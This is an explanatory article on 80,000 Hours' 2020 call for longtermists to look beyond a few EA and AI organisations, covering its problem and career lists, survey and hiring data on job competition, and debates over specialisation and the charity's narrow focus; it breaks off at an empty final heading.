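# 80,000 Hours' 2020 call for longtermists to consider a wider range of jobs and problems

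## What did the June 2020 posts say, and who wrote them?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and gives career advice. On 29 June 2020 its director of research, Robert Wiblin, told people who wanted to improve humanity's long-term future that many of them were considering too few employers, kinds of career and problems. *Consider a wider range of jobs, paths and problems* (2020) argues that the world is big and the best opportunities are unlikely to be limited to the few places its readers already knew well.

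Those readers mostly came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good. Many also accepted longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very long-term future. In *#71*, an episode of the charity's podcast, Wiblin, Harris and Todd (2020) took "long-term" to mean more than a hundred years ahead and possibly more than a thousand. Wiblin argued for longtermism in three steps: the welfare of future people counts for something, there could be an enormous number of them, and some things we do now, such as stopping an asteroid, would affect them predictably. His guest, Benjamin Todd, added that any of the three could easily be wrong, but that the stakes were large enough for the mere possibility that they were right to matter a lot.

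Wiblin wrote the June post for his personal Facebook page, where it was well received, then copied it to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He had led 80,000 Hours' research into careers since 2015, according to the charity's *Author archive*. The post draws on two lists, one of problems and one of careers, which his colleague Arden Koehler had posted on the Forum on 22 and 26 June. Wiblin credited her with most of the work on both. Her lists present the organisation's views ("we think"), while Wiblin's post gives his own impression, and they sometimes differ in detail. Todd, who was chief executive of 80,000 Hours and had founded it with the philosopher William MacAskill, raised related doubts in a podcast that September.

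### Why readers were looking too narrowly

Wiblin complained that people fixated on a few explicitly effective altruist, longtermist or AI-related organisations. These included AI laboratories such as DeepMind as well as EA organisations (employers that explicitly identify with effective altruism). He thought some of their projects were great, but that it would be "both crazy and impossible" to cram thousands of people into these organisations any time soon. He also did not think they were the natural place for most people to start a career, even people who might want to work there later.

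He was unsure where the narrow focus came from but offered five guesses. These organisations publish and promote most of their work, so they are easy to see online. People enjoy working with those they already know or who share their outlook. Taking a job there is less intimidating than pioneering a path alone. It also feels safe and legitimate, because the people one meets immediately recognise that the work is worthwhile. Finally, 80,000 Hours, among others, had talked about these organisations the most.

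The charity's publications support the last guess. It kept a list of priority paths, its name for the careers it recommended most strongly. When 80,000 Hours first listed ten of them, some time before 2020, one was working in effective altruist organisations, and another was operations management in organisations focused on effective altruism and global catastrophic risks. The rest included AI policy, technical AI safety research, expertise on China, and quantitative trading to donate the earnings. The charity warned that all ten were extremely competitive. Two months before the June posts, Todd (2020), in *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide)*, said that the charity devoted at least half of its effort to English speakers aged 20 to 35 with perhaps a 5% chance or better of entering a priority path. Someone at that threshold would very probably need a different career, which raised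 the question of what it should be.

Wiblin feared three results. The first was too little innovation and independent thinking. The second was that some people would fail to find useful work because they kept applying for a tiny number of positions that they were unlikely to get or that did not suit them. The third was that people would build less career capital (the skills, connections, credentials and reputation that let a person do more good later) than they might have. He did not quantify any of these.

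He admitted that the message was not new. The charity had been asking its audience to consider a wider range of options for a while, but he doubted that enough of them had heard. In the March podcast, which Wiblin and colleagues had recorded in November 2019, Todd said that people easily settle on the organisations with "an official EA stamp". He said the option readers most neglected was government and policy work, although the charity had been "banging on about it". The June posts added specific alternatives.

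### More problems

80,000 Hours uses "problem area" to mean a global issue that someone can focus their career on. In April, Todd had listed the charity's priorities as AI, biological risks, nuclear security, extreme climate risks, institutional decision-making, building effective altruism, and research into global priorities. In June, Wiblin shared 17 more problem areas that might be as good to work on.

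80,000 Hours explained in Koehler's post why some people should leave the established areas. People differ in talent, experience and temperament, so many could do more good elsewhere even if one problem is the most pressing for someone who could succeed equally at anything. A larger community also has more reason to spread out, because extra people on the same issue eventually add less, and what an explorer learns about a new issue is worth more when many others can act on it. The charity was also far from certain that its ranking was right.

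Many of 80,000 Hours' advisers guessed that, ideally, 5–20% of the movement's resources would go to issues it had not historically worked on much. Koehler thought the actual share was well below that. Neither estimate was based on a calculation, but they give a sense of the proposal's size. Even at the top of the range, four fifths of the resources would stay where they were.

Some of the 17 need little explanation, such as reducing the chance of war between great powers or safeguarding liberal democracy. Others are stranger:

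- Stable totalitarianism is the worry, which Koehler took from Bryan Caplan, that a more unified world government, life extension or better surveillance could let dictators hold power for much longer than they have so far.
- An s-risk is a risk of an outcome much worse than extinction.
- Investing for the future means building funds that could survive for more than a century and still serve their purpose, which hardly any existing financial vehicle can promise.
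- Space governance concerns who may claim what beyond the Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 stops countries from claiming sovereignty there, and attempts to agree on more have failed.

Koehler gave four replies to the objection that work on space governance is premature because settlement is so far off. Treaties are hard to renegotiate, so early ones tend to last. Countries may find it easier to agree on a fair division while none of them can foresee which rules would favour them. AI or atomic-scale manufacturing could make settlement happen sooner. And once settlement becomes possible, there will probably be a rush to set the rules, which will go better if somebody has prepared.

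Wiblin's list of 17 items differs slightly from Koehler's, which changed as readers commented. His has a separate item for research into human enhancement, while hers instead has one on malevolent actors, about keeping people with traits such as psychopathy and sadism out of powerful positions.

In a postscript, Wiblin named eight more problems that "some other people think are neat" but that he was more sceptical about: economic growth, science policy, looser migration rules, slowing ageing, better institutions for development, space settlement, lie detection and the welfare of wild animals. These made up the second tier of Koehler's post, problems that 80,000 Hours thought were likely to be somewhat less effective to work on for the long-term future than those on the main list. Wiblin left out another group in her post, which mattered for nearer-term reasons and included mental health and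 smoking in the developing world.

### More career paths

80,000 Hours compiled the careers list by asking six advisers which paths more people in effective altruism should explore and which they thought were undervalued, including by 80,000 Hours itself. An idea had to look promising for the long-term future and fall outside the existing priority paths. If two advisers named it, the charity leaned towards including it. Staff then spent a little time on each candidate and wrote up those that seemed best. This was a reasonable way to decide what to look into, though a weak basis for choosing a career, and Wiblin offered the write-ups only as a starting point.

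Koehler wrote that some entries, such as policy work outside AI and biological risk, were likely to become priority paths or merge into existing ones. Information security might already be as promising for many people as a priority path, but the charity had not studied it enough to know. Someone who could succeed equally in research management or a priority path would usually do more good in the priority path, but research management could still be the best choice for a substantial number of people, depending on personal fit (how well a person can expect to do in a given path). The charity could not recommend some paths widely, however much good people might do in them, because they had room for few people, carried unusual risk, or both. One example was becoming a public intellectual, because few people succeed and those who promote a mistaken idea, or promote a good one badly, can do harm.

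The policy entry's examples include making elections more secure so that democracies do not slide into authoritarian rule, promoting international cooperation, cutting extreme climate risks, and giving future generations some representation, as a bill before the UK parliament proposed to do. 80,000 Hours did not know which of these aims was best, and suggested starting in a plausible area, building knowledge and career capital there, and judging later which policies to pursue. Todd had already described think-tank internships, political campaigns, and work for a member of Congress as ways into policy. He said in the podcast with Wiblin and colleagues that many of these jobs take people straight from an undergraduate degree.

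Information security means protecting systems from theft, tampering and misuse. Longtermists care about it because those systems may hold, for example, advanced machine learning or bioengineering. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of longtermist work, had found few security experts who focused on catastrophic risks, and they predicted high demand for such people over the next ten years. Koehler also reported the view of the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who agreed that the field would become crucial but doubted that AI and biological risks were special cases.

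The suggestion to specialise in Russia or India extends the charity's older advice about China, which was that people who help western organisations understand and cooperate with a major power may do a lot of good. Koehler had in mind someone skilled enough to write a newspaper article about longtermism in Russian, and she thought the path suited people who came from the country or had spent a substantial time there. A Forum reader then made a case for Indonesia. *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020), which 80,000 Hours put on its website in August, widened the entry to any "potentially powerful country". It advised people at the start of their careers to consider which countries would be most influential in a few decades.

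The case for becoming a personal assistant is that if a very good assistant makes someone 10% more productive, the assistant has about a tenth of that person's impact. That is a lot if the person's work is valuable enough, so the choice of whom to assist matters most.

Over the summer, 80,000 Hours scaled back its claims about formal verification more than those about any other entry. Formal verification is the use of software to prove that a program has certain properties. In June, Koehler suggested that it might help prove that an AI system would reliably do what we want. Commenters with experience in the field doubted this, and by August 80,000 Hours wrote only of solving "some sub-parts" of that problem.

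Wiblin listed 13 paths, at least one of which, non-technical work at leading AI labs, is close to the established areas. He left out a path that fits his theme better than most: picking a neglected problem, learning the field and publishing the findings. Koehler pointed out that even a negative result would save other people time, but she thought this path needed an especially enterprising and creative person. She said something similar about both lists as a whole. People who leave the established areas get less training and support, and may have few colleagues who think about impact in the same way.

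### More jobs

Wiblin's last piece of evidence was the charity's job board, where he counted open positions by subject.

| Subject | Positions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI, technical and policy | 131 | 35% |
| International coordination | 95 | 25% |
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | 66 | 18% |
| Other longtermist work | 37 | 10% |
| Nuclear issues | 34 | 9% |
| Institutional decision-making | 11 | 3% |
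| Total | 374 | 100% |

Almost two thirds of the listings were therefore outside AI, assuming no job appears under two headings. But his point was that many of the jobs were at organisations that readers had never heard of and that had nothing to do with effective altruism. He did not say how many, and the counts by subject do not show this. He added that some of the jobs were useful mainly as preparation for something better.

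The job board was incomplete. One person ran it, and by Todd's account the charity reviewed 20,000 listings in 2019 and posted 1,000. But 374 openings were still too few for the thousands of people Wiblin had in mind, and he also suggested graduate study in subjects from economics to biodefence, expertise on some aspect of China, and civil service jobs with room for promotion. Because such choices can feel riskier than joining one's friends, he asked readers to show a bit more respect to people who had the courage to make them.

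Wiblin wrote that anyone who could get a job at DeepMind or Open Philanthropy should probably take it, but he objected to thousands of people planning their careers as if there were no other options. The next day, a reader asked whether he believed that impact was spread more evenly across organisations than people assumed, or only that applicants should spread themselves more evenly. The post is compatible with either view.

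## Were applicants crowded into a few employers, and are they still?

Wiblin did not say how many people were applying to the same few organisations, but a Forum post had already described one applicant's year of job hunting. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, published under a pseudonym in February 2019, reported 20 applications and no offers. All the applications were for work on the long-term future, on building the EA movement, or on related activities such as grant-making. Together they took seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The applicant guessed that including the time spent finding vacancies, choosing among them and looking into visas would roughly double that total.

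The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. Several acquaintances with similarly strong records had each applied for at least five such positions without getting one.

Half of the applications went to four organisations, which fits Wiblin's complaint. They were Open Philanthropy; the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs events and supports local groups; and two university centres that studied catastrophic risks, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. But the list makes the year look a little worse than it was, because the applicant dropped out of three of the processes and wrote speculatively to two other organisations, one of which decided not to hire anybody.

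Max Daniel, who had also been looking for work, replied with time records for 2018. Daniel had spent at least 220 hours on changing career, not counting a week in San Francisco for a conference and 250 hours of study. About 101 of the 220 hours went on specific applications. The Future of Humanity Institute accepted Daniel onto its research scholars programme after a 30-hour application, whereas the anonymous applicant had spent 50 hours applying to the same programme and failed at the second work test. Daniel could spend this much time because of savings of more than $10,000 and parents to move back in with, and thought that the movement was losing people in less comfortable positions.

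These accounts show that an excellent academic record was not enough, and that a well-qualified person could lose two months of work to applying. They cannot show how common the experience was, because people choose whether to publish them.

### Where people hoped to work and where they did

Both had applied to be research analysts at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Muehlhauser gave the employer's side in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*. Open Philanthropy hired five people, although more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share its aims. It put candidates through three remote work tests and an interview, then gave 12 of them a paid three-month trial. Muehlhauser suspected that several of those it turned down could excel there in future. But Open Philanthropy had too little capacity to assess and use all its able applicants.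 Much of the work was new, it lacked training materials, and staff usually needed about two months of the trial to judge whether someone was a good fit.

Of the 58 candidates who did best on the work tests, 90% had heard about the job through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none had come through cold outreach.

The best evidence for the movement as a whole is a survey that members choose whether to answer. *EA Survey 2019 Series: Careers and Skills* (Rethink Charity, 2020) reported that 37% of those who described their career plans hoped to work at an EA organisation. Respondents could pick several paths, and 38% picked earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate. Of the 688 people who hoped to work at an EA organisation, 147 picked no other path.

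Among respondents, 607 had applied to an EA organisation or planned to work at one but had never worked at one, while 207 said they worked at one at the time. That is about three hopefuls for every existing job, and most of those jobs were not vacant. Some of the 607 may have been years away from applying, so the ratio does not measure competition for any given post. Still, when Rethink Charity asked what kept people from becoming more involved in the movement, 23% said it was too hard to get an EA job.

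The people hoping to work at EA organisations had somewhat different experience from those who had worked there. Among current and former staff, 31% had at least three years' experience in management, compared with 21% of the hopefuls. The hopefuls more often had experience in government and policy, which is odd given Todd's view that government was the option readers most neglected. Some people with a policy background were apparently trying to get into EA organisations.

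Another 1,610 respondents had never worked at an EA organisation, applied to one or planned to, so Wiblin's complaint does not describe everyone in effective altruism. It may fit longtermists better, because people who had worked at EA organisations, or hoped to, gave AI risk an especially high priority. It may also fit 80,000 Hours' own audience better, because people it had coached were more likely to have applied to EA organisations. Coaching could have steered them towards those jobs, or people who already wanted them could have sought coaching.

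Actual employment was much more spread out. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, respondents who were not students split almost evenly among EA non-profits, other non-profits, government, think tanks and advocacy, and for-profit work with or without earning to give. In these years, people crowded into the same few employers in their hopes and applications, but most of them worked elsewhere. In the 2024 survey, the most common strategies for having an impact through a career were research, at 18.5%, and earning to give, which had risen from 10.2% to 15% in two years. Those answers give no sign that the movement had converged on a few employers, though they do not identify where respondents worked.

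### Why so many people wanted the same jobs

In March 2019, a month after the anonymous applicant's post, Forum users explained the preference partly as a matter of signalling. Someone looking for a collaborator, or a group leader deciding whom to invite to a retreat, needs a quick way to tell how committed people are and how well they understand effective altruism. Having a job at an EA organisation is one such signal, and so, to a lesser degree, is wanting one. A researcher at a more influential think tank might have to work harder to be taken seriously. A local group might count a member who turned down a hedge fund to apply to CEA as a success, but be less sure about one who had started an economics PhD.

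These jobs were also easier to find, because 80,000 Hours emailed people about them and they appeared on websites people already visited. Looking elsewhere meant learning about a second field as well as effective altruism. Wiblin's own guesses a year later were much the same. Nobody in the discussion had measured how strong the preference was, and its main proponent admitted not knowing how widespread it was.

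One commenter put more of the blame on how 80,000 Hours measured its success. The charity scored each person who changed their career plans because of it. As it described the system in 2015, someone who moved to a highly effective organisation such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, or who became a major donor or advocate, scored 10. Someone building career capital to work on a pressing problem scored 1, and someone who had found better career capital but was less clearly focused on such a problem scored 0.1. The commenter argued that a student group following this measure literally would get everyone planning to work at Open Philanthropy and call that success, even if few of them would ever get in.

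Another commenter replied that the metric followed whatever the charity thought most important, which by then included government, industry and academic roles. The commenter also thought it reasonable to give more credit for work already being done than for preparation that might lead nowhere. Staff at 80,000 Hours broadly agreed. They said they judged the larger changes case by case, could give a 10 for an especially valuable training position, and considered whether people had followed through. EA organisations accounted for only 25% of the top-rated changes. Another commenter thought even that was high, given how few such organisations there were.

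The criticism is more valid for the 2015 wording than for the 2019 scoring. The critic worried more about other groups adopting the scores than about how 80,000 Hours used them, and no one in the exchange named a group that had adopted them.

Richard Ngo (2019), in *The career and the community*, thought that the pressure would exist even if all the formal advice were right. The people who gave out money and advice in the movement tended to work at EA organisations, and younger members admired them and wanted to stay around them. Each organisation also had a reason to encourage as many applicants as possible. As more people applied, the jobs became more selective and prestigious, and everyone became more likely to assume that so many applicants must be right.

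Ngo argued that most people should spend at least the first few years of their careers building career capital, usually outside EA organisations. In Ngo's view, most of the best mentors and most of the experienced people worth knowing were outside the movement, and people could take more risks in a job that was not their main goal. EA organisations would also find candidates with a track record easier to judge and would spend less time supervising them. Some people would discover that they could rise a long way where they already worked. Ngo wanted the movement to have senior executives at the World Bank, but thought it hard to tell a student to risk a career on becoming one. After a couple of years in that line of work, a person would have a much better idea of their chances.

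The argument assumes that the most important skills transfer fairly well between jobs, and that what people do in their first few years matters much less than what they can do later. Ngo flagged both assumptions but did not try to prove them. Ngo guessed that a new graduate takes between six months and two years to become a net benefit to an employer, and called the guess "very uninformed". The EA jobs might also be gone by the time people came back for them, though Ngo expected the number of jobs to keep growing. Ngo made an exception for people who were clearly an excellent fit and could learn very fast.

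### Competition since 2020

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) nearly doubled its staff in 2021, but its jobs were still competitive. *Is it still hard to get a job in EA?* (CEA, 2022) gives figures for 12 roles that CEA recruited for between January 2021 and April 2022. Each drew 54 applications on average. Five were standing invitations to express interest, which led to no hires. For the seven ordinary vacancies, CEA hired about 2% of applicants.

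People disagreed about whether 2% is low. CEA had hired one of 52 applicants for a product manager job. It compared this with technology companies that hired about 4% of applicants, and first described the chances of an offer as similar. A commenter pointed out that the companies had offered jobs to roughly 8% of applicants and about half of those people had declined, while everyone CEA offered a job had accepted. CEA removed the sentence but maintained that the comparison could not show much. When it advertised a second product manager job, which reached job boards outside the movement, applications rose to 113, though its standards had not changed.

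CEA was right that the number of applicants depends heavily on advertising. The acceptance rate is harder to dismiss. It suggests that successful candidates had few alternatives they liked better, although it is based on only about seven offers.

The same figures help explain why the anonymous applicant's search took so much time. CEA estimated that people who got past the initial screening spent an average of 1.9 hours on the later stages, compared with about 15 hours per application in the 2019 account. Most people leave after a short task or interview, but those who nearly succeed may do a work trial of 20 hours or more. The time burden therefore falls mainly on good candidates who repeatedly come close to being hired.

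Numbers reported in 2025 are higher. Ball (2025), in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, had applied for about 25 roles since January. She said most had attracted 300 to 400 applicants and one, at Open Philanthropy, more than 1,200. She concluded that the supply of people had far outgrown demand. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that five of its own hiring rounds had drawn between 91 and 137 applicants each, though a recent search for an adviser may have reached about 500. The staff member also noted that the charity's job board now listed 715 positions, almost twice Wiblin's count in 2020. She thought it likely that many of them received few or no applications from Forum readers, but had no data from the employers to confirm this.

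The figures of 54 and 300 or more come from different employers, and software now lets people apply for many jobs with little effort, so the increase does not mean that competition rose sixfold. One commenter was sure that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications to Open Philanthropy had no chance.

Some employers meanwhile struggled to hire. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal welfare, advertised about 3,000 jobs from 2021 to 2024. Employers had to re-advertise 18% of the roughly 380 jobs it considered high-impact, compared with 2.5% of the rest. A representative attributed this to the difficulty of finding people with the right seniority, skills and outlook who could also work in the region and accept the salary. A field can have many applicants and still have unfilled jobs if most of the applicants lack something particular that employers want.

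Farestvedt and Williamson (2025), in *Applying to EA orgs?*, described people in this position. Both recruit for Ambitious Impact, which trains people to start charities. Before getting that job, Farestvedt had applied to 16 EA organisations and spent more than 100 hours on the search, despite having held four part-time roles in the movement. Williamson described a "good applicant doom loop", in which employers judge candidates in similar ways, so someone with one weakness, such as little work experience, repeatedly reaches the late stages without being hired. Sending more applications of the same kind only brings more tests. Among other remedies, he recommended working outside effective altruism. One reader, who had found that employers in the movement called back more readily when they saw EA experience, asked whether jobs outside it were really easier to get.

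That doubt is reasonable, at least for charities. Idealist, a job site for social causes, surveyed more than 5,800 hiring managers and job seekers in the American non-profit sector in late 2025 and found that hiring there was unstable too (Idealist, 2026). Some of what applicants experienced in 2025 may have had little to do with effective altruism.

AI safety may be different. In 2019 Forum users thought technical AI safety less prone to the problem, because machine learning PhDs and the leading laboratories offered clear routes in and could take a lot of people. Experience was scarce, as only 13 of the 1,206 people who told Rethink Charity about their skills that year had at least three years of work or graduate study in the field, but there could still have been many beginners. Ngo, who worked in AI safety, had once been fairly sure that it would be easy to get into, an impression picked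 up mostly from fellow students. Ball reported hundreds of applicants across the causes she had tried in 2025 but gave no separate count for AI safety, so her evidence doesn't show whether the field is now as crowded as the other causes she tried.

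## If a few jobs do far more good than the rest, should people still spread out?

Adam Scholl, a reader who questioned Wiblin the day after his post appeared, suggested a cause of the crowding that was not among Wiblin's five guesses. Some people expect the vast majority of the good to come from a small group of organisations, most of which they already know about. If they are right, it seems sensible to keep trying for jobs at those organisations, however many others are doing the same.

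Gavin Taylor replied that impact could be just as concentrated as Scholl supposed, but that people might have identified only some of the best organisations, and others might not exist yet. If applicants spread out, the known organisations would probably still fill their jobs, and some of the people who went elsewhere might discover or start an organisation that the movement later valued just as highly.

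The application figures from later years support the first half of this argument. An employer with 300 applicants for a job can lose many of them without much harm, unless the best ones leave. The second half is more speculative, since Taylor gave no examples and most people who explore will not find such an organisation. It is also advice for a whole movement, whereas someone deciding whether to apply to DeepMind needs to know what difference they personally would make.

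### What one more applicant adds

That difference can be small even when the job is very important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post does 100 units of good with the best applicant in it and 95 with the second best. If there are 100 applicants, each equally likely to be the best, then each has a 1% chance of adding 5 units, so applying adds 0.05 units in expectation. If a much less important job, worth 10 units, would otherwise stay empty, taking it adds all 10, which is 200 times as much.

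Now suppose the second-best applicant would manage only 40 units, so the gap is 60, and one particular applicant has a one in four chance of being the best. Applying is then worth 15 units in expectation, which is more than the 10 from the other job. With this gap, applying is better whenever the applicant's chance of being the best is above one in six. With a gap of 5, the other job is always better, because applying is worth at most 5 units.

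Wiblin had already taken up this question in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019). Some of the charity's readers had concluded that there was no point in applying for a job with many applicants, because somebody just as suitable must already be among them. Wiblin answered that this depends on how ability is distributed. The gap between the top two applicants shrinks as more people apply if the strongest are all about equally good, but it can stay large even among hundreds if a few people are far better than everyone else.

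The evidence on hiring is mixed. Muehlhauser suspected that several people Open Philanthropy had turned down could excel there, which suggests a small gap between the people hired and the next-best applicants. But employers in animal welfare had to re-advertise nearly a fifth of their most important jobs, which suggests that in those cases even the best applicant was not good enough. Anyone using this argument has to guess how large the gap is for the particular job.

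A person can also apply for the important post and still take the other job if the application fails, so the choice is less stark than the comparison between 15 and 10 suggests. In the second example, applying with the other job as a fallback is worth 22.5 units, which is 15 from the chance of getting the post plus three quarters of 10. Applying takes time, about 15 hours per application for the anonymous applicant of 2019, plus whatever preparation the post requires. Fifteen hours is little compared with several years in a job, but years of training that only a handful of employers value is a much larger commitment, and Wiblin's advice matters most to people who are about to make it.

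The sums so far leave out what the runner-up does next. With the small gap of 5, the two applicants together do 110 units of good if the best applicant takes the important post and the runner-up takes the job worth 10, and 105 if they swap. So the best applicant should take the important post, provided that the runner-up will then do something else useful. If the runner-up would do nothing of value instead, the best applicant does more good by taking the lesser job and leaving the post to the runner-up, because 105 is more than 100. Wiblin could therefore tell people to take a job at DeepMind or Open Philanthropy if they got one and still tell everybody else to look further afield, since it is safer for the best applicant to take the post when more runners-up look elsewhere.

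### Todd's portfolio

All these numbers assume that somebody knows how much good each job does. In *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, a podcast from 1 September 2020, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) discussed how far people who accept longtermism can disagree about that. Wiblin told listeners at the start that Todd's remarks were not official positions of 80,000 Hours.

Todd divided longtermists by their views on when the most influential moments will come and whether we can identify them. Patient longtermists think the present is no more influential than many later times. They would rather build up money, knowledge and a movement to use when better opportunities arise. Urgent longtermists think some of the key moments will come in the next few decades, and most believe they know what to focus on. They usually focus on existential risks, which are risks of permanently losing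 most of the value of the future, though a few care more about other lasting changes, such as which values advanced AI might lock in.

Todd called another urgent view "broad longtermism". It holds that the next few decades are unusually important but that we do not know which risks matter most. Its supporters work on things that would help against many risks at once, such as preventing war between great powers, since countries at war with each other cannot cooperate on anything else.

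Todd thought these groups differed mainly in how they would divide up the effort. Even the keenest patient longtermists would spend something on today's problems because a few very good opportunities exist now, though perhaps only half a percent of the total where others would spend 4%. He therefore wanted a portfolio, with some of the charity's readers pursuing each kind of longtermism. He gave Koehler and colleagues his rough impression that many longtermists would think it reasonable to put 10% of the movement's resources into broad longtermism, and that it was getting "much less than a couple of percent".

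Todd leaned mostly towards reducing existential risks, with patient longtermism second, and gave the broad view only a little credence. He could still want more people working on it because returns diminish as more people join the favoured approach, a reason Koehler had listed.

Koehler pointed out that plenty of people outside effective altruism already try to prevent wars and promote economic growth, so the movement's small share of that work might not matter. Todd replied that growth was a complicated case, since it mostly brings the same future sooner and the technology that comes with it creates risks as well as reducing them. He accepted that great power conflict was not especially neglected. This weakens his argument considerably, because returns diminish with everyone's work on a problem, not just longtermists'. Justifying the 10% requires a further claim that outsiders are missing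 something. Koehler had made such a claim in 80,000 Hours' June list, arguing that peacebuilding is not always aimed at preventing the worst wars, but she did not show how much useful work remained.

Todd also told Koehler and colleagues that longtermism itself could be wrong, because it was a very new philosophy. If he gave it up, he might adopt something closer to conventional economics, which counts benefits over hundreds of years but discounts the later ones heavily. AI alignment and preventing pandemics could easily remain top priorities on that view. So for Todd, doubt about longtermism is only a weak reason to leave the established areas.

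### Specialise or stay flexible?

Todd was less sure what a person who accepts all this should learn. Career capital can be specialist, like training in machine learning for someone who wants to do AI safety research, or transferable, like management skills. The advice would be to pick one of the priority paths if specialist career capital is best, but closer to "become really good at something" if transferable career capital is. Todd thought the charity leaned towards specialist career capital and that this might be a mistake.

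He suggested imagining the situation in 20 years, when either today's priorities still hold or something more pressing, which he called "cause X", has overtaken them. The next step is to compare how much better off the specialist is in the first case with how much worse off in the second. If, again with invented numbers, specialising leaves someone 30 units ahead if the priorities hold and 20 units behind if they do not, it is the better choice unless the chance of a cause X is above 60%. If cause X is only slightly more pressing, the specialist can keep working on the same problem and lose little, which strengthens the case for specialising.

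Todd had no estimates for this comparison. He thought that uncertainty favoured transferable skills, and that someone who needs both transferable and specialist skills should get the transferable ones first, while it is still easy to change direction. But many of the highest-impact jobs eventually require specialist knowledge, and the gains from having it seemed large. He also thought people could build transferable skills outside consulting. A civil servant or a journalist, for example, can work on many different problems over a career. In the earlier podcast with Wiblin and colleagues, he said that a magician who might land a major television show in India had better prospects doing that than becoming a consultant. The magician would learn about the media and build an audience in an important country.

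Todd leaned further towards specialising when he considered the movement as a whole. He thought that in ten years, 10,000 experts in different, potentially relevant fields would be more useful than 10,000 McKinsey consultants. Todd (2017), in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, had already argued that coordinating with other people makes it more important to specialise and to share what one learns. An individual who specialises may choose a field that turns out not to be needed, but a group with specialists in many fields will probably have somebody who can help with cause X, so people can spread out without becoming generalists. Todd remained unsure which kind of career capital most people should prefer, and thought that either could make sense depending on their opportunities.

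Personal fit gives a more direct reason to spread out. Todd worried that the charity's lists were so concrete that people would choose from them and become fairly good at something when they could have been outstanding at something else. For example, the charity slightly favoured economics over psychology because an economics PhD is useful for policy and for research into global priorities. Somebody who could have reached the top of psychology and done something really innovative might instead struggle through economics and end up a bit above average, which Todd thought would be worse for the world.

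Koehler pointed out that the answer depends on the size of the difference, and that someone only slightly better at psychology than at economics might still do more good in economics. She also thought the charity's emphasis could be a useful corrective, since people have been told since childhood to choose a career by their strengths. Todd mostly agreed, but feared that the most devoted readers had by then heard too much of it. They were probably also the most likely to apply to the same few organisations. He had told Wiblin and colleagues that the rankings were prompts for brainstorming and could not be a list of the best careers for everyone. He also recommended that people generally take whichever option would do the most good if it went well, as long as they had clear backup plans.

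### A narrow service for a wide audience

In April, Todd had defended a narrow focus for 80,000 Hours itself. Half or more of the charity's effort went to people who might enter a priority path. It aimed to put about 30% into other ways of working on its priority problems, or on problems that might become priorities, and the remaining 20% into a wider range of roles and problems. Todd noted that this was in line with the views of Forum members.

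He also listed people whom other groups would have to serve, including people over 35, people who wanted to work on global health or factory farming, and people who could move into a high-impact career that was not a priority path or close to one. Wiblin addressed roughly that last group in June. On 27 May, Todd cited great power conflict as a longtermist problem that the charity would not cover for some time and that another group could take on. Great power conflict was the first item on Wiblin's list a month later.

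The charity's main constraint was staff, with about 14 people for six priority areas. One-on-one advice took three or four hours per person, and the charity could speak to only about a fifth of applicants.

The most popular reply came from a commenter called weeatquince, who had spent several years trying to build groups that did not favour any one cause. Weeatquince thought there was a good case for the charity's approach but had also seen its drawbacks. Some people had drifted away because they thought effective altruism was now only about the long-term future. One had pretended to be very interested in AI to get career coaching. Weeatquince had felt that a coach at 80,000 Hours had a hidden agenda to push AI, and worried that newcomers would suspect a bait and switch, in which the movement offers to help them do good and then reveals that it had the answer all along.

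Todd agreed that the charity should pay more attention to its effect on the community, and its 2019 review had listed its failure to do so as a mistake. But he thought that covering more causes would mean spending effort where it did far less good. The charity also had to be honest about its rankings, and promoting causes that its staff did not rate highly might create the bait and switch that people complained of. He would rather have the career advice for each cause, such as global poverty, come from people who prioritised that cause.

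The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that civil servants have political views and still give ministers impartial advice, and that most organisers of local groups do much the same. The commenter added that one central organisation with a wide remit would confuse people less than several small ones. Todd answered that the charity had a duty to improve lives as much as possible, so it had to choose between causes, and that GiveWell covered only global poverty without this causing trouble. He accepted that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented itself as a more general source of advice than it was, and said he was sorry if this had disappointed people or delayed alternatives.

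Todd and the commenter eventually agreed that they differed over how to trade off inclusiveness against impact in a few key areas. If some causes are hundreds of times more effective than others and the charity can tell which, Todd's policy is hard to fault. The commenter was less certain about how causes compare, and the 17 extra problems Wiblin shared in June gave that uncertainty some support.

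A narrow service is consistent in principle with broad advice, because a small organisation can do the most good by helping a few people well, while most of the people it cannot help do the most good elsewhere. But this only works if those people can get help from somebody else or manage alone. Todd knew of two new groups, one mainly for undergraduates and one for animal advocates. Peter Hurford, another commenter, thought the biggest problem was that nobody else was introducing people to effective altruism on any scale.

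Another problem is that readers who see most of the detailed guidance going to a few paths will conclude that those paths are the ones that matter, even if they read otherwise in a Forum post. Todd had argued that readers would reasonably judge the charity's values by its actions, which was his reason for not promoting causes that its staff rated lower. The same reasoning applies to how the charity spends its time. Michelle Hutchinson, who gave one-on-one advice, similarly said that people might think she wanted them to work on pandemics rather than cybersecurity just because she knew more about pandemics and could point them to more resources.

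One reader of Wiblin's post, LuisMota, agreed with it but did not know how to act on it. LuisMota had planned for the possibility of not getting into a top path, but knew too little about the alternatives to choose one. LuisMota thought the charity could help without writing about each alternative in detail. It would be enough to explain how to investigate an unfamiliar field, how to find employers in it and what to do after failing to get the job one wanted. LuisMota also asked for accounts of people who had done this successfully. In several years of career planning, LuisMota had found plenty of material on why to choose a path but much less on how to enter one.

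### Objections to the lists

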